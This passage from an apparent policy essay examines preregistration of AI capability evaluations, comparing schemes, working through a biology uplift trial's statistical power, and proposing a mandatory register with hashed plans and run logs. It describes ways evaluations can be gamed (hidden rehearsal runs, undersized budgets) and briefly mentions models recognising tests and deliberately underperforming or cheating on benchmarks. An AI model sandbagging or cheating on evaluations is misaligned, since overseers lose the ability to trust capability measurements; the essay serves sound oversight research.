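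It is also a poor fit for uplift studies because it treats the AI system, rather than the people using it, as the subject of the test. RAND, an American research organization, had included such studies in its *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. According to Carro and colleagues, the RAND document recommends preregistration at the design stage as a gold standard but gives few details on how to do it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions other recommendations from the RAND document, including specifying the prompting techniques and computing budget and giving scores for comparison.

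### Vaccaro's template, field by field

Vaccaro's template is for researchers who study AI systems much as psychologists study people, so it isn't designed for evaluating dangerous capabilities. But it fixes far more of the configuration than the other schemes do. The right-hand column shows what the invented developer might enter.

| Field | What the researcher enters | Entry for the laboratory test |
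|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date of access | The version of May 12, before safety training |
| Settings | Randomness, computing limits and retries | 50,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, one attempt |
| Prompt | The full text, word for word, and any material the model can look up | Prompt 9, attached |
| Earlier trials | Prompts and models already tried, and whether the results shaped the plan | 14 prompts tried on 20 other tasks, of which prompt 9 scored highest |
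| Main analysis | Primary outcome, statistical method and decision rule | Average of ten runs, with 45% or more counting as over the threshold |
| AI graders | The grader's version and prompt, and how to settle disagreements | Two graders, with a biologist deciding if they disagree |
| Exclusions | What to do with refused, garbled or blocked answers | Rerun crashes once and count refusals separately |
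| Robustness checks | Every variation to be tested, all of which must appear in the report | The same test with web search |
| Later stages | Rules for changing the test partway through | Switch to a harder set if a pilot scores above 90% |
| Sharing | Where the outputs, data and code will go | Full logs to an outside reviewer |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection hasn't begun | Signed on June 1 |

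The researcher must also say which analyses will test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, and keep the two apart in the report.

Drug registries have no close equivalent to the field for earlier trials, because an earlier drug trial would normally have its own entry. An AI tester, however, can try 14 prompts in an afternoon without leaving a record. Vaccaro doesn't regard this as misconduct, since most prompts need some work. She worries that the researcher may have chosen the final prompt because it happened to produce the expected pattern, and she thinks readers should know how many others the researcher tried.

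Readers would interpret the same entry differently in a capability evaluation. They would want the developer to have tried many prompts, because a serious attacker would. They should worry if the developer had tried only two, or had tried 14 and registered one of the weakest.

Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest researcher could lie in this field or in the attestation. She argues that a written statement makes lying riskier, especially if the researcher also has to share raw outputs and code.

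Registering a prompt word for word brings back the problem that the British institute avoided by leaving prompts out of its plans. Vaccaro suggests getting around it by registering a set of configurations and a rule for combining their results. The rule could be to report the worst case, which for a dangerous ability would be the highest score. The developer could register ten prompts, run them all and compare the highest score with the threshold. Luck would inflate that score, as it did for the highest of the ten runs in the earlier example. The error would be on the cautious side, and the developer could correct it by rerunning the highest-scoring prompt on new tasks.

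Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that they could hardly see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it makes a hidden search easier. She points out that researchers who combine published studies can also redo their analyses at almost no cost, and that registries for that work now have wide support.

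Another objection is that AI researchers can publish their code and let others rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that the code shows only the final version, not the earlier attempts. Outsiders also can't rerun a frontier developer's tests on a model it hasn't released.

Under the template, a researcher may depart from the plan after disclosing and justifying the change. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. She also suggests that funders consider requiring preregistration for grants. Those are effective ways to influence academics, but a developer publishes its own safety reports and doesn't need a grant.

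### Standards for reports written afterwards

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Reed and colleagues used it to grade three developers' safety reports. The grades measure how well a developer describes a test, not whether the test was good or its conclusion correct.

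Under one of STREAM's criteria, a developer should state what findings would have proved its conclusions wrong, and whether it registered these conditions in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer can therefore get credit for registering a plan, but STREAM doesn't provide a place to register one, and a report can satisfy nearly all the other criteria without one.

The developer that kept the lowest of ten runs could follow STREAM without disclosing the other nine. For full credit, a report must give the number of runs behind the published statistics, and the developer could correctly write "one". STREAM also expects developers to give results from major variations on the test, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that they tried none. But repeats of the same test aren't major variations.

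Under STREAM, a developer gives sensitive details only to an independent body, such as a government institute, which adds a statement to the public report. This arrangement would also work for preregistered plans.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) presents a public database that combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Its framework, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice, includes items on preregistration and on the protocol before a run, but the database leaves such commitments to separate preregistration systems. The database collects most of its information automatically from published material, and the team feared that asking testers to enter more by hand would discourage them, as earlier forms had.

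That is probably right about adoption, but it means an entry can look complete even when no outsider knows what the tester had planned. In any case, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. In paired reports from developers and outside testers, the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could seldom check a developer's figure against anyone else's.

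### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Fixed before the test | When | Who sees it | After a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tasks, scoring, analysis, elicitation guidelines, form of claims | Before setting up the model | Staff and outside advisers | No stated rule |
| PREP-Eval | Goals, methods, analysis, timeline | Step 3.2, before data collection | The public or chosen reviewers | Explain it at step 6.4 |
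| Vaccaro's template | Full configuration and main analysis | Before data collection | The public | Disclose and justify it |
| RAND suggestions | The analysis | Design stage | Few details | Few details |
| Network guidance | What to measure and which tasks to hold back | Before the final run | No lodged plan | Record each change |
| STREAM | Nothing | After the test | Readers of the report, or a third party for sensitive details | Not applicable |
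| Evaluation Cards | Nothing | After publication | The public | Not applicable |

None of these schemes includes a penalty for undisclosed deviations or makes a named body responsible for comparing the plan with the report. In 2004, journal editors could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but nobody has comparable power over a developer's safety report.

For the laboratory test, a PREP-Eval plan could have listed only "the best available prompts" and still covered every phase. Vaccaro's template would have required the prompt itself, so a reader could see at once if the developer had used a different one.

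### Who has lodged a plan

The clearest examples come from researchers who test other people's models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, the study that preregistered for models not yet released, has a public plan dated March 25, 2026, on AsPredicted, a registry for research plans. The researchers had first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, which the paper reports as a pilot. The plan fixed those configurations, the datasets, the exclusion rules and the outcomes. The paper also separates the one later model used as the confirmatory test from five used for exploratory follow-ups.

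*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers stored their predictions and scoring criteria in git, a system that records every change to a file. They also computed a digital fingerprint of the text, which would no longer match if anyone altered it. Their software stopped the run if a company's server returned a different model version from the one in the plan. If they found a real flaw in a criterion after seeing results, they created a new version with its own fingerprint and flagged the deviation in anything they published under the new version.

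The paper says that tampering would have to be visible in the git history, which is true if someone else already has a copy. Otherwise, the user can rewrite the history. Its dates are no safeguard, because they come from the user's own computer. A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed, but not that it existed before the test. Depositing the fingerprint in a public registry before the test would show that it did, without revealing the plan. This could suit a developer with dangerous test questions.

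Public plans from frontier developers for testing dangerous capabilities are hard to find. Some companies have committed to parts of a plan, such as the threshold that Anthropic published for each test of Claude Opus 4, but a threshold first published after the test has no public date showing that it was set beforehand. A developer may also have filed plans privately with a government institute or an outside reviewer, but readers of its safety reports would know only if the developer or the recipient told them.

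## How a preregistered AI evaluation could still mislead

Suppose the developer in the laboratory example registers a detailed plan on June 1, follows it exactly and reports a score below its 45% threshold. An outsider who compares the plan with the report will find no deviations. The score could still mislead, because the developer may have run the test privately in May, written the plan before anyone knew how to get good results from the model, or chosen a test too small to detect the danger.

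### Rehearsal runs

Before registering a plan, a tester can do a rehearsal run to see how the registered run is likely to turn out. An AI developer can rehearse an automated test many times in an afternoon, which a drug company can't do with a trial that takes two years and 400 patients.

Suppose the developer privately tries several prompts, and the model solves 50% of the tasks with the best prompt and 38% with a hasty early one. The developer registers the hasty prompt, draws 100 new tasks and runs the test as planned. The score will fall below 45% about 91% of the time. New tasks would protect readers if the developer had merely been lucky in May, but 38% is the model's true success rate with that prompt, so a test with 1,000 tasks would make a score below 45% almost certain.

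Some economists doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when experiments are cheap. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used AI models in place of human subjects. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They asked 2,400 times, varying the price and the political views the model had to adopt. They say their experiments ran in minutes and cost a trivial amount. As Vaccaro presents their argument, preregistration suits ordinary experiments because the expense already discourages researchers from trying one version after another. If an experiment costs $1, a researcher could try every version first and register the one that worked.

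Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. That holds for a researcher who registers before starting to search, but a developer that has already searched can fill in the form just as easily. Her template has a field for earlier trials, but it helps only if the developer fills it in honestly.

Horton and colleagues can tolerate some hidden searching because they treat simulated results as leads that researchers still have to confirm with real people. A safety evaluation often has no later experiment to correct its errors.

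Preregistration is still useful despite this objection. Once a developer has lodged a plan, it can't quietly switch prompts after an unwelcome result, and an investigator could later expose a false statement about earlier runs. But the date on a plan for a cheap automated test is only weak evidence that the developer didn't already know the result, whereas the date on a drug trial plan is good evidence that the company didn't.

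### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose the best remedy so far in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. A researcher registers the whole procedure and a description of which future models will qualify, then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model that any company releases. Because that model has not been released at the time of registration, the researcher can't test the procedure on it beforehand.

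Thomas and colleagues tested how well this works on questions whose answers they knew, so that they could recognize a false finding. They asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They also gave models 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair kept by one person on consecutive days, and asked which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

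They asked these questions in 11 configurations. One used a neutral prompt, another included a hint that polished wording was a sign of AI, and several put ten items into one prompt. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

The team applied all 11 configurations to 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and arranged the models in order of release. Whenever a manipulation succeeded on one model, they checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model that gave usable answers. The share blocked is

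manipulations that failed on the next model / all manipulations that had a next model

| | Successful manipulations | Blocked on the next model | Share blocked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (54% to 88%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58% to 84%) |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

The last row covers tests that Thomas and colleagues couldn't have run before filing their plan. Its cases also count in the rows above. xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify, six days after they filed the plan. Seven configurations had manipulated the previous model, GPT-5.4, but only one of them worked on Grok.

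A researcher could try to game the method by registering the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Even then, at least 60% of manipulations failed. The method didn't seem to hide real effects either. When the team resampled the diaries so that the later day actually had fewer calories, a test on the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The wait would also be short, with a median of about ten days until one of the four companies released a new model.

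Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the plan could still be manipulated with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search through them would need only one that worked.

The food diaries may make the method look more powerful than it is. A model that answered at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results, models reached that threshold in 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%), and 12 of those 44 manipulations (27%) succeeded again on the next model. Because the two rates are so close, many of the "manipulations" were probably luck. Luck doesn't carry over to the next model, but the developer in the example has found a prompt that really does make its model perform worse.

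### A developer's own next model

An outside researcher usually gets access to a model on its release date, so registering a plan before then usually rules out trial runs. The model's developer, however, has already been running early versions and could have tried the evaluation on them. To provide the same protection, the developer would have to register its plan before it had any working version of the model, perhaps before training began. The plan would also have to define which model qualifies, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition. Otherwise the developer could skip an inconvenient model by calling it a special variant.

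Successive models from one company may also share weaknesses. Thomas and colleagues therefore analyzed each company's models separately. At least half of the manipulations failed for every company, although some of these results are based on very few cases.

Their model-by-model results are less reassuring. Manipulations succeeded again in seven of 11 cases when the next model came from the same company, compared with 11 of 56 when it came from a different one. One prompt, which praised AI detection and gave rules for doubtful cases, succeeded in the peer review task on five OpenAI models in a row, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because the 11 same-company cases come from two pairs of models, with the models in each pair released within two weeks of each other. But a developer that tests only its own models shouldn't expect to block 73% of manipulations.

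The study also measured manipulations that create a false effect, but a developer near a threshold would gain from settings that hide a real ability. Some of those settings would obviously lower the next model's score too. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, describes a test on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The test used a deliberately small budget of one attempt and at most five steps. The paper discloses this limit and warns that a score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. A developer could register the same five-step limit for a model it hadn't yet built and be fairly confident of a low score.

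*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports this for the same benchmark. Success on Cybench rose as the researchers allowed more money and more tokens, though the size of the increase varied widely from case to case. On a separate set of defensive tasks, a larger budget produced no meaningful improvement. Registering for the next model therefore deals well with accidents and with prompts tailored to one model, but does little about a test that gives every model too small a budget.

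### A plan older than the model

The earlier a developer registers its plan, the less chance it has to rehearse the evaluation, but the less it knows about how to bring out the new model's abilities. A prompt or harness that worked well for the previous model may keep the new one from performing as well as it can.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built from real software flaws, tested AI agents with spending limits from $1 to $10 per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at the low limits because it charged more per token and ran out of money sooner. With enough money, it could achieve the best results of any model. A plan that fixed a low dollar limit before anyone knew the model's price could have ranked a strong model as a weak one, even if nobody intended to mislead.

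A model that keeps hitting its token limit isn't always held back by it, though, and a tester can find this out only by raising the limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, and the researchers concluded that the model was simply wordy.

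That suggests registering a rule instead of a number. The plan could commit staff to doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than two points to the score. Vaccaro allows such rules, and gives the example of a researcher who promises to add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. The developer would be following its plan even though the final setting depended on the model.

Such rules cover only the problems that somebody foresaw. A puzzlingly low score led OpenAI to notice that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was discarding its model's reasoning. A plan registered beforehand would have had no rule for that. This matters because, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains, a developer that fails to elicit an ability may conclude that the model doesn't have it. The paper proposes that regulators require developers to state that their elicitation was adequate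 and submit their reasons to outside experts. If the reasons don't hold up, the paper argues, the developer shouldn't be able to use the low score as evidence of safety, and regulation could require development to stop.

### A one-way rule

A developer could be free to improve its methods after lodging a plan, provided that the improvements can't make the model look safer. Under a one-way rule, an unplanned change would count toward the safety decision only if it raised the measured capability. If *S*₀ is the score from the registered configuration and *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the scores from unplanned ones, the developer compares its threshold with

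*C* = max(*S*₀, *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ)

Suppose OpenAI had registered the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness for Astra and then tried its own memory features. Astra would have scored 62.7% on the planned run and 99.9% on the unplanned one, and the higher score would count. If the memory features had lowered the score, 62.7% would still count. OpenAI would have to report every score either way.

The rule is lopsided because a test that understates a dangerous ability may result in other people being harmed, while one that overstates it makes the developer pay for safeguards it didn't need.

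Luck would cause some false alarms. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% under every configuration, below the 45% threshold, and the developer tries ten configurations on 100 new tasks each. The chance that at least one score reaches 45% is about 86%. If the developer then reran the highest-scoring configuration on another 100 tasks and used only that result, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 18%. The one-way rule therefore needs an exception for a rerun that the plan describes in advance and that uses the same settings.

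Testers should sometimes correct a score downward, because a model may have seen the answers during training, as OpenAI suspected when Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, or may have cheated. METR already had a rule for cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester without one would have had to use the estimate that counted cheating as success, however unrealistic it was. The plan should therefore specify how the tester will treat cheating and leaked answers, and someone outside the company should have to approve any other downward correction.

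In uplift studies, the one-way rule should also be limited to changes that help people get more out of the AI. These studies measure the gap between people with AI and people without it, so a careless team could widen the gap by giving the control group worse tools.

The biggest problem is that the rule gives a developer no reason to look for improvements. If extra work can only raise the score, a developer that hopes for a low one will run the registered test and stop. The plan could require a minimum effort, such as a certain number of staff hours or a round of extra training on similar tasks. An outside team could also try to beat the developer's score, and its result would count if it was higher.

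Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to show that they tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities if the worry is misuse by people, because testers can have advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no clear way to show this if the worry is what a model might do on its own, because testers then have to get close to the limit of the model's ability without knowing where it is.

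A one-way rule would probably work well against a developer that wants to explain away a high score, but it would do much less about one that never gets a high score because it doesn't try very hard to get one.

### The novice biology trial

A developer can also register an honest plan, do its best with the model and still learn very little because the test is too small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an unusually careful study, illustrates this most clearly.

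In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that lacked the usual filters on dangerous biology. Participants worked alone on harmless versions of tasks involved in making a virus. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

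Only four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was far from significant.

Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial on AsPredicted before the participants started, and lodged a separate analysis plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts learned who had used AI. They disclosed two changes that could have affected the main result. They replaced the planned significance test because it isn't reliable with so few successes, and they lowered the standard for producing enough virus to a fifth of the original because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach it. Both changes came before unblinding, so they couldn't have chosen them to favor either group.

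The paper also reports many other results, and the plans help a reader decide how much weight to give them.

| Analysis | When the team chose it | With AI | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | Before the trial | 5.2% | 6.6% | *p* = 0.76 |
| Cell culture, all participants | Before unblinding | 68.8% | 55.3% | *p* = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | Before unblinding | 79.7% | 62.5% | *p* = 0.025 |
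| Success on a typical task, from a model that pools all five tasks | After seeing the results | – | – | 1.42 times as likely with AI (0.74 to 2.62) |

Without a plan, someone could have led with the third row to show that AI was dangerous, or with the first to show that it was safe. Hong and colleagues led with the first because they had committed to it. They label the last row as post hoc, and its interval is compatible with no effect.

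Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also mentions a positive trend, with the AI group ahead at 16 of 17 steps. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people attempted all the steps and many steps depended on earlier ones. A group that led at the start of a task would therefore tend to keep leading.

### What 153 people could detect

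A test's statistical power is the chance that it finds a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Let *p*₁ be the true success rate without AI, *p*₂ the rate with it and *n* the number of people in each group. The typical result, measured in standard errors, is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. With 153 people split evenly, *z* is 0.066 / 0.048, or about 1.38. A two-sided test at the 5% level, like the one in the migraine trial, requires a *z* of at least 1.96. On a bell curve centered on 1.38, about 28% of results are above 1.96, so the trial would miss a doubling nearly three times out of four.

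Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Its lower significance threshold, 1.645, somewhat improves the odds of a significant result.

| True success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | Power, two-sided test | Power, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 times | 11% | 18% |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 28% | 39% |
| 19.8% | 3 times | 69% | 79% |
| 26.4% | 4 times | 93% | 96% |

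These figures are approximate because the bell curve fits poorly when so few people succeed. The team's own calculation gives similar results, with a power of about 36% if AI doubles the odds of success (raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%) and 73% if it triples them.

The result therefore rules out very little. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The paper's abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That accurately describes the people in the trial, but a developer that quoted it as proof of safety would be claiming more than the primary outcome supports. The paper acknowledges that the trial was underpowered.

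Based on simulations and pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect a difference that large. But the tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than the researchers had thought.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that outside experts made the same mistake. They asked 77 people to predict the trial's results, and the median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists did worst, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%. If the superforecasters' medians had been correct, the trial's one-sided test would have had about 46% power. The survey took place too late to change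 the trial, but a future team could collect forecasts before deciding how many people to recruit.

A developer that hoped to find no uplift could get the same result on purpose. It could register a trial with 150 novices and a very hard task, run it impeccably and truthfully report no significant difference. The plan would not reveal whether the developer had been unlucky or cynical. (There is no sign of cynicism here, although the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

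### Making an inconclusive result count as inconclusive

A good plan would state the smallest uplift that matters and the study's power to detect it. To have 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with a two-sided test, a team would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in all. This calculation fails if the actual success rate differs from the assumed one, as it did for Hong and colleagues.

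A safer remedy is to require the developer to show that the model is safe, as a non-inferiority trial requires evidence that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse. The developer would register a margin *M*, the largest uplift it considers tolerable, and could claim that the uplift was below *M* only if the whole 95% interval was. A small trial produces a wide interval, so the developer would gain nothing from recruiting too few people.

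In the novice trial, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6. These data would have been inconclusive if *M* had been 5 points but would have supported a claim of safety if it had been 10, even though a rise of 10 points from 6.6% would mean that two and a half times as many novices succeed. Somebody other than the developer should probably choose *M*, and biologists and security experts may disagree about its value.

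Like every non-inferiority trial, this remedy also has the weakness that sloppy work makes two groups look alike. In the AI group, participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never showed the AI a picture of their work. People who used it more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture, so low use may not explain the result. A third group with an experienced biologist on hand would show whether the trial had assay sensitivity, meaning whether its tasks could detect any help at all.

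A trial with 640 novices, or more if it included a third group, would be slow and expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight-week trial, and the team added them to the AI group partway through. Even those models were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A developer that had to finish such a trial before each launch would have to either release new models less often or test models it had already replaced.

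Tests on a computer are quicker than laboratory tests and produce more successes to count. *llm novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on written biology tasks as those without it, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The result is clear, but answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. A developer may have to choose between a precise measurement of written answers and a less precise one of laboratory work, which is the real concern. A registered plan at least shows which the developer chose before seeing the results.

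### Leaked tasks and models that recognize a test

Publishing a plan can spoil the test it describes. If the plan includes the tasks, later models may learn the answers during training, which would inflate their scores. A developer could also cite the leak to dismiss a worrying result. The developer can avoid this by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the tasks and giving the tasks to an outside body, but readers then have to trust that body's judgment of the tasks' quality.

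A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Barnett and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance among the ways that testers could miss a dangerous ability, and a model might recognize a test more easily if its training data included a public description of it. A fixed plan does not protect against this, because the developer could follow the plan exactly without knowing that the model had deliberately underperformed.

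## What a mandatory register of AI evaluations would need

The schemes described so far let developers decide whether to file a plan. A law could instead create a register and require developers to enter every important capability evaluation before running it. Lawmakers would have to decide what goes into an entry, how much of it stays secret, and what happens to a developer that leaves an evaluation out.

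### Registers of models

Several people have proposed a register of AI models, which would serve a different purpose from a register of evaluations. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a confidential database of frontier models. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to register its size, the computing power and data used to train it, a rough description of its design, and the security around it. The developer would then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Other risky industries already have similar registers. The European Union, for example, requires chemical companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

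The proposed entry also includes the methods and results of the developer's own evaluations. But the developer may fill in the entry after the tests are over, so it could run a test ten times and report only the lowest score. Medicine has a list of approved drugs, but it also has trial registers, where doctors can see which trials began, including those whose results were never published.

McKernon and colleagues deliberately ask for little beyond information that developers already have. To reduce paperwork, they would let a developer keep entries up to date only for its most capable models. A register of evaluations couldn't use the same limit, because developers need the tests to identify their most capable models. It could still build on a register of models, which would give each model an official identity that a test plan can refer to.

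### A sample entry

The table shows a possible entry for a test of hacking ability. The developer, the model and all the numbers are invented. The test measures how often the model can turn a recently disclosed software flaw into a working attack without human help. The developer has said it will add safeguards if the true rate is 20% or more. A government institute runs the register and holds the tasks.

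| Field | Illustrative entry | Abuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training run 7 and every version made from it, tested without refusal training | Testing a weaker version, or calling an inconvenient model a special variant |
| Task set | 400 flaws that the institute draws at random from 2,000, all disclosed after the training data ends | Picking tasks for their likely result, or dismissing a high score as leaked answers |
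| Minimum elicitation | 300 staff hours, ten prompts, three harnesses and one round of extra training, using 200 separate practice tasks | Stopping after a hasty attempt |
| Computing budget | $50 per attempt, doubled on the practice tasks until a doubling adds less than two points | Giving the model too little time or money to succeed |
| Comparator | The previous model, which solved 12% of an earlier draw; the run is void if it now solves under 8% | Using a faulty test that makes every model look weak |
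| Number of runs | One, with five attempts per task; any success counts | Keeping the lowest of several runs |
| Cheating | Counts as failure if the institute agrees that it was cheating | Choosing the scoring rule after seeing the score |
| Refusals | Rerun once, then count as solved | Letting refusals hide an ability |
| Sample size and power | 400 tasks, giving a 91% chance of passing if the true rate is 14% | Running a test too small to be informative |
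| Score that triggers safeguards | 66 or more tasks solved | Moving the threshold |
| Dates | Plan lodged June 1, run starts June 15, results due July 13 or before release, whichever is earlier | Burying an unwelcome result |

Each entry in the register would identify the model by its training run, because names are easy to change. A company can sell one model under two names or call a late version a prototype, but hiding a training run that occupied thousands of chips for weeks would be much harder.

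Safeguards start at 66 tasks out of 400 (16.5%), even though the threshold is 20%, to allow for luck. As in a non-inferiority trial, the developer has to show that the whole 95% interval lies on the safe side of the limit. If the model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it passes only if

*p* + 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) < 0.20

The left side is 19.9% with 65 tasks solved and 20.1% with 66. The rule gives the developer a reason to run a large test.

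| Tasks | Most the model can solve and still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 14% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 46% | 5% |
| 200 | 30 | 70% | 4% |
| 400 | 65 | 91% | 3% |

With only 100 tasks, a model well below the threshold would fail more than half the time, and its developer would pay for safeguards the model didn't need. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If most of the 400 flaws came from the same few programs, the test would be less informative than one with 400 independent tasks, so the institute should draw the flaws from many programs.

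The comparator, the developer's previous model, checks that the test works, as the established drug rather than the placebo does in a drug trial with assay sensitivity. The developer already knows roughly what that model can do, so a very low score would mean something was wrong with the test. A model that really solves 12% of such tasks would score under 8% on 400 of them less than 1% of the time, so an 8% cutoff would reject few sound tests.

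Minimum elicitation is the hardest field to write. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on European standards for AI testing, suggests that developers document the staff hours and calendar time they spend on an evaluation. Hours are easy to count, but a developer could spend many of them on poor elicitation, so the one-way rule would still need an outside team to try to beat the developer's score.

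Developers already report some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares European requirements with what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. The disclosures include flexible token limits in hacking tests. A register would require developers to state such limits before testing.

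### Sealed plans

Publishing attack tasks with instructions for getting a model to solve them would help criminals and leak the answers to later models. The register would therefore need to publish part of each entry and keep the rest secret.

The simplest arrangement is for developers to give the full plan to a government institute. The public would see only which model was being tested, for what kind of danger, when the developer filed the plan and when the results were due. The institute's staff could read the rest, object if the computing budget for the tests was too small, and later compare the plan with the report. Outsiders would have to trust the institute's judgment and security, and the government may want to use the working attacks it collects.

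A developer that doesn't want to hand over its plan could instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, the digital fingerprint that the researchers testing AI models on physics used. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the file.

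The developer would publish the string on June 1 and reveal the plan after the test. Anyone could then put the plan through the same formula and check that the strings match. If the plan is short and predictable, an outsider might discover it early by hashing guesses until one matches, so the developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

### Why the register also needs a log of runs

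A hash proves that a plan existed on June 1, but not that it was the only one. Someone could seal a prediction that the home team will win in one envelope and a prediction that it will lose in another, then open only the correct one after the match.

A developer could do the same with test plans. Suppose its model's true success rate is exactly 20%, which gives the model about a 3% chance of passing a single test of 400 tasks. The developer writes 20 plans, each with its own 400 tasks, publishes their hashes under different project names, and runs all 20 tests. The model has about a 49% chance of passing at least one, and if it does, the developer can reveal only that plan. If the plans also differ in their prompts or budgets, the chance of a pass can be even higher.

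A numbered log would expose this. The software that runs the model would number every test in a single sequence and record the time, the model version and the plan the test belonged to. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so deleting or altering an entry would break the chain from that point on. The developer would publish the latest hash every day or send it to the institute, because otherwise it could change the log and recompute the hashes without being detected.

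The public part of the register could be as short as "20 plans filed, 20 runs completed, 1 result reported". Readers could then ask about the 19 unreported results without access to anything secret.

Developers test their models constantly during training, so a log could contain thousands of runs, most of them of no interest. Software would therefore have to keep the log, and the developer would have to label each run as practice, monitoring or a registered test. A developer might relabel a disappointing registered run as practice, but the institute could see the change if the log had recorded the run's plan number when the run began.

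The log can't record a test on a computer that isn't connected to it. Holding the final tasks at the institute solves part of the problem, because the developer couldn't run them without asking for them, but it could still rehearse on similar ones. Outsiders would learn of such runs only if an inspector had access to the developer's computing records or an employee reported them. A hidden run would usually involve several people, any of whom might do so.

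### Who could compel entry

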